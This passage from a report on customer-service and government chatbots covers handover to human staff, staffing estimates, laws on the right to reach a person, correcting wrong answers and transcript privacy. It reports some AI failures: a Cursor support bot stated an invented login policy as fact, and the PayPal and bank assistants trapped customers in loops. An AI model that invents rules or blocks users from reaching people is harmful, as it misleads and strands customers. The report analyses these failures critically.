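Showing when a rule took effect can also help readers notice a mistake. A business owner who reads that a minimum wage has applied since 2018 has a reason to ask whether it has risen. ACUS recommends showing when the tool was last updated, but an agency can update its chatbot today and still leave a page from 2021 among its sources. It is more useful to tell the owner when the rule took effect and when someone last checked it.

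An operator can test an answer's wording before release by showing it to users and asking what they would do next. If people who read the bereavement answer still plan to pay first and apply later, the airline needs to rewrite it, even if its lawyers think it is clear.

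## Handing over to a person and correcting errors

A good answer sometimes ends by telling the user to call someone, but that helps only if staff answer the phone and know the rule. Handover means passing the user and the conversation to a person. The operator has to decide when to hand over and employ enough people to do the work. It also needs a plan for wrong answers that it discovers after users have read them.

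### When to hand over

The confidence threshold accounts for only one reason to involve a person. A chatbot should hand over in at least six situations:

| Trigger | How the software can detect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a person | A button that is always visible, or words such as "agent" and "human" | A bank customer types "let me talk to someone" |
| Low confidence | The score falls below the threshold | Repeated drafts give two different fees |
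| Conflicting sources | A check finds different rules on two retrieved pages | One page allows refund claims after travel and another forbids them |
| High or irreversible stakes | The question matches a list of topics | A tenant asks whether she has to leave her flat this week |
| A deadline | The user or the retrieved page mentions a date | A credit card payment is due today |
| Signs of distress | The user's wording, or several failed attempts in a row | A man asking about probate writes that he can't cope |

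The chatbot should hand over to a person whenever a user asks, without requiring a reason. The other triggers involve some guesswork. Many upset people write calmly, and an angry user may just dislike chatbots. When a user seems distressed, the chatbot should therefore offer a person and let the user choose.

A deadline also determines how fast the handover has to be. If a grant application closes at midnight and the staff return at nine, their answer will come too late. The operator can have staff write advice for common deadlines in advance. For example, if the rules allow it, the chatbot could tell applicants to submit an incomplete form on time and add the missing documents later.

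### What the member of staff needs

Suppose the licence applicant asks whether the city's new procedure covers her weekend food van, and the chatbot can't tell. The person who takes over should receive:

- the transcript, including anything the chatbot has already told her, so that he can correct it if necessary
- the pages the chatbot used, with their dates
- the open question in one sentence, such as "Does the new procedure cover a van that trades only at weekends?"

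A language model can write the one-sentence summary, but it may leave out a fact that turns out to matter, so the summary should not replace the transcript.

Without the transcript, the applicant has to explain everything again. Users of Atlanta's 311 chatbot already had to answer several rounds of questions and start over if they made a mistake. One of them wrote in the city's survey, "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" Zhou and colleagues also found that residents could not see how or when the city would deal with their requests. A chatbot that hands over a question should tell the user who will reply and by when.

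The member of staff also needs the authority to give an answer the applicant can depend on. In *Heckler*, Travelers kept answering a question it should have referred to the department that could decide it. Someone who can only read out the web page the chatbot has already summarised adds very little. For each topic on its handover list, the city should name an office that can settle the question and reply in writing. If the first person can't answer, they should pass the question on and give the applicant a date for the reply, because an employee's guess may be no better than the chatbot's.

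Staff may also need help to understand what went wrong. Blank and Osofsky found that lawyers at US agencies were often unsure how their agencies' automated tools had developed the guidance they gave. A lawyer who can see the pages the chatbot retrieved is much more likely to notice that one is out of date. If the licensing office decides that weekend vans are covered, it can add a sentence to the page so the chatbot can answer the next person who asks.

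### How many staff it takes

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and hands over 5% of them, and each handover takes a staff member 12 minutes. The 5,000 handovers would take 1,000 hours a month, which requires 8 people working 125 hours each. If the chatbot handed over 15%, the work would take 3,000 hours and require 24 people.

These numbers are minimums, because they assume that users arrive at perfectly even intervals. If the office is open for 200 hours a month, 8 people are enough to keep 5 on duty. All 5 would have to be busy every minute, and the queue would keep growing. A standard formula for call centres, Erlang C, gives a more realistic estimate. It assumes that users arrive at random and that nobody gives up waiting:

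| | 5% handed over | 15% handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers a month | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Hours of work | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Minimum number of staff | 8 | 24 |
| Staff needed so that fewer than 5% of users wait over 15 minutes | 12 | 28 |

The smaller team must grow by half to keep waits short, while the larger one must grow by only about a sixth, because random peaks matter less when more people share the work. Small cities could therefore save money by sharing a team for general questions, though each would still need its own staff for questions about local rules.

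A good transcript also saves staff time. If reading it takes two minutes less than asking the user to repeat everything, the operator saves 167 hours a month at the 5% rate, which is more than one full-time employee works in that time.

### Hidden exits and repeated loops

If each handover costs $8, as assumed for the imaginary city, cutting the handover rate from 15% to 5% saves $80,000 a month. The operator can do this by improving the chatbot's answers or by making it harder to reach a person. A manager who looks only at the handover rate can't tell which method lowered it.

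*Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, described customers stuck in "doom loops" of repeated, unhelpful replies. One customer had a credit card payment due that day, but the bank's virtual assistant kept sending them in circles, and they expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Another had received a demand for a debt they said they did not owe. The company's chat told them to log in, which they couldn't do because they had no account. Some chatbots recognised a dispute only if the customer used particular words.

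The report cited an estimate that chatbots saved about $0.70 per customer interaction. At 100,000 conversations a month, that would be $70,000, less than the $80,000 it would cost to raise the handover rate from 5% to 15%. The comparison is rough, but a manager who has promised the saving has a reason not to make it easy for customers to reach a person. The CFPB also suggested that some companies might deliberately use automation because it may be less likely than a person to waive a fee.

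Complaints can't show how common these loops were, and many banks then used simple scripted chatbots. But the problem has continued with newer technology. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, Elliott (2026) describes how Amy Pollick sought help from PayPal after hackers took the $125 in her account. The company's assistant, which introduced itself as generative AI, said it could not process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer. This happened four times. The loop, which may have been a fault rather than a policy, kept her from getting through to a person.

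A long wait can keep people from reaching a person, just as a missing button can. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only about 28% of that group said they would wait more than five minutes. People may be more patient in practice than in a survey, especially when they have money at stake, but many will probably leave before a 20-minute queue ends.

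An operator can check whether its chatbot makes it hard to reach a person by tracking how many of the users who ask for one get through, how long it takes and how many leave first. It should also have staff pose as customers and try to reach a person.

### The right to reach a person

The European Union's Directive 2023/2673 gives this right to consumers who buy financial services at a distance, such as insurance on a website. Member states had to adopt national rules by 19 December 2025 and apply them from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023).

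If a company uses online tools, Article 16d(3) of the text published by the Council of the EU gives the consumer the right to request and obtain "human intervention" before signing the contract, in the language of the pre-contract information. After signing, the consumer has this right only in justified cases. If the two sides disagree about whether the company explained its product adequately, the company must prove that it did.

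The directive's introduction, reproduced by Eurlexa, specifically mentions chatbots. It says that help from a person should be free and available during business hours before the contract is signed. After that, the justified cases for such help could include a renewal or "major difficulties for the consumer". A European in Pollick's position could argue that a hacked account is a major difficulty, but her claim would be weaker than that of someone who had not yet signed up. The article sets no time limit for reaching a person.

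Ireland has put the directive into its Consumer Rights Act, so consumers there can ask for a person instead of an AI chatbot when they buy financial products online, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026). The directive does not cover someone who asks an airline's chatbot about a bereavement fare. As of June 2025, EU consumers had no right to a human that applied across all sectors, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025).

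Spain has gone further with Law 10/2025, which came into force on 28 December 2025 and covers essential services and large companies in general, according to Cuatrecasas' *Publication of the Customer Service Act* (2025). Garrigues' *The new customer service law reshapes consumer protection* explains that companies must provide a human agent on request, respond to 95% of requests within three minutes and publish an audit of their service. In the staffing example with 5% handed over, a three-minute standard for handovers would require 15 people instead of 12.

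California's AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027, as reported in PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The final text, available in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), requires them to:

- let customers ask for a person through ordinary commands, menus or speech, on every platform where they offer customer service
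- make a good faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to give a specific appointment within one business day
- try to keep later holds to 15 minutes each and the total wait to an hour.

An earlier draft of the bill would have required companies to provide a person within five minutes. CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of business groups, argued in April that the bill would raise costs, put stress on employees and make service worse. CalChamber is right about costs, since short waits require spare staff. But the final law leaves companies some flexibility, because it accepts "commercially reasonable" efforts and excuses them during emergencies.

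The law's weaknesses mostly affect customers. An appointment tomorrow doesn't help someone whose payment is due today. Customers cannot sue under the law. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law also doesn't require the person who answers to have any authority, so a company could comply by promptly connecting everyone to staff who can only repeat the chatbot's answer.

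From January 2027, people in Colorado who receive an adverse automated decision on matters such as credit, housing or jobs will have the right to request a review by a trained person who can overturn it, according to Elliott. Giving the reviewer that power is a good model for chatbot handovers, even though a wrong answer about a refund deadline is not a decision of this kind.

There is no comparable federal rule for US businesses. In August 2024 the White House announced that the CFPB would begin writing a rule to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but the bureau never proposed the rule.

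The California law covers only private businesses, so it does not protect users of government chatbots. For federal agencies, ACUS offers non-binding advice. It recommends in paragraph 4 that automated tools not displace an agency's other ways of helping people find the law. Under paragraph 10, the tools should put users in contact with a person if a question goes unanswered or the user is having difficulty. Someone who receives a clear but wrong answer fits neither description. To protect these users, an agency has to add its own triggers for a handover, such as high stakes or conflicting sources.

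### What to do after finding an error

ACUS recommends in paragraph 16 that agencies let users give feedback or report errors. The reports should go to someone who can act on them the same day. When one arrives, the operator should take these steps:

1. Save the evidence. Before anyone changes anything, copy the conversation, the pages the chatbot retrieved, its instructions and the version of the model. Otherwise the operator may never learn what caused the error.
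2. Suspend the topic, and send questions about it to staff.
3. Correct the source document if it is wrong, then check that the search system has replaced its old copy. Ask the question many times and in different words before letting the chatbot answer it again.
4. Find the people who received the wrong answer and tell them.
5. Decide whether to honour the answer.
6. Publish the correction.

Suspending a topic before anyone has confirmed the error can be worthwhile, because a short suspension costs little. Suppose a user reports that the chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a permit, and 50 people a day ask about it. If the report is right and the mistake costs each of them $200, a day's delay costs $10,000. Sending all 50 to staff costs $400. The suspension is therefore worthwhile if the report has more than a 4% chance of being right, as long as staff have time to answer.

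The operator should suspend the whole chatbot if it can't tell which other answers are affected. An outdated page usually affects one topic. An invented rule is more worrying, because the same fault could make the chatbot invent answers on any subject.

To find the people affected, the operator has to search the logs for the wrong answer, not just the original question, because customers who asked about "compassionate travel" or "a flight to a funeral" may have received the same wrong refund rule. The operator can write to those who were logged in or left an email address. New York could not have done this because its logs were anonymous. A chatbot can solve this problem by offering, under each important answer, to email the user if the answer turns out to be wrong.

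Anonymous users need a public notice, on the chatbot's page and wherever else they are likely to see it. A useful notice gives the dates, the mistake, the correct rule and what to do next. New York could have written: "Before 29 March 2024, our chatbot told some businesses that they could refuse cash. This was wrong. If you stopped accepting cash, start again now, and call 311 if you have received a fine." Trade groups could have passed this on to their members. A notice about tips should also have gone to restaurant workers, most of whom had probably never used the chatbot.

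Companies are usually free to honour a wrong answer, and it may cost less than they fear. If 40 customers had each lost $650.88, as Air Canada's customer did, paying them all would have cost about $26,000. The company should offer the same terms to everyone who received the answer, or only people who complain will benefit. A public body often has no power to grant what its chatbot promised, but it can consider waiving a penalty, accepting a late application or using a compensation scheme if it has one. It should not honour an answer at someone else's expense, for instance by letting employers keep their workers' tips.

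In paragraph 13 of its recommendations, ACUS says agencies should correct errors promptly and keep a searchable public archive that identifies and explains each update. Someone like the café owner could use the archive to support her account of what the chatbot told her. But few people will search an archive for a mistake they don't know about, and ACUS doesn't recommend in paragraph 13 or 16 that agencies contact the people they misled.

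### How Cursor corrected an invented policy

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that they were being logged out when they switched between devices. Some emailed the company's support address, and a chatbot signing as "Sam" replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy, which did not exist. Goldman (2025) reported the case for Fortune in *A customer support AI went rogue*.

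A user posted about the logouts on Hacker News and Reddit, and other customers began saying they were cancelling their subscriptions. The number of cancellations is unknown, and *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database describes them only as reported. Customers who cancelled because of the policy, which didn't exist, had relied on the answer, and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, lost their business.

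Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy," according to eWeek. He said customers could use Cursor on several machines and that an AI support bot had given the wrong answer. He also apologised and said the company was investigating the logouts, which he later traced to a security update. Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*, a brief summary and a weaker source, adds that the company fixed the fault, announced refunds and began to label its AI-written support replies.

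Most of this was well done. Truell plainly stated the mistake and the correct rule where customers were discussing it. Labelling the replies also addressed some users' complaints about a lack of transparency.

Goldman thought the response seemed "too little, too late". Anysphere could easily have improved it by emailing everyone who had received the false policy, since the bot had answered by email and the company had their addresses. That would have reached customers who never read Reddit, including some who might have been about to cancel.

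A handover rule could also have limited the damage. Several customers were asking about the same new problem, and software that checked the draft answer against the company's documents should have found no support for the invented policy and passed the question to a person. That person might have recognised a fault and told the engineers. The invented policy gave customers an explanation for the logouts, so they were less likely to report a bug.

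### The privacy cost of transcripts

An operator can't find the people it misled without records of their conversations, but those records can harm the same people. Users tell official chatbots about illnesses, debts and immigration problems, and anyone who stole the logs would have these details. The operator might also use the logs against users. For example, a café owner who asks the city's chatbot whether she can refuse cash reveals that she may already be doing so. If business owners suspect that inspectors read the questions, some will stop asking and others will use a general assistant instead.

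Anonymous logs like New York's reduce these risks, but they make it impossible to send anyone a correction. Giving users a copy of the conversation preserves their evidence without requiring the operator to keep anything, but it doesn't help the operator find everyone else who got the same wrong answer.

A reasonable compromise is to store transcripts and contact details separately, linked only by a reference number. Users could choose whether to leave an address, which the operator would use only to send corrections. Software can remove names and account numbers from the transcripts, but other details may still identify someone, such as "I sell dumplings from a van at weekends" in a small town. The operator should also bar its inspectors and debt collectors from searching the logs, and say so next to the chat window. Under paragraph 12 of the ACUS recommendations, agencies should disclose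 how they store and use the data, but the paragraph doesn't limit what they may do with it.

How long to keep transcripts depends on how late a mistake can cause trouble. A city can delete questions about opening hours within weeks. Someone who follows wrong tax advice may not hear from the tax agency for years, so deleting her conversation after 90 days would probably destroy the agency's copy before either of them knew it mattered. The agency should keep transcripts of tax questions for as long as it can still demand payment.
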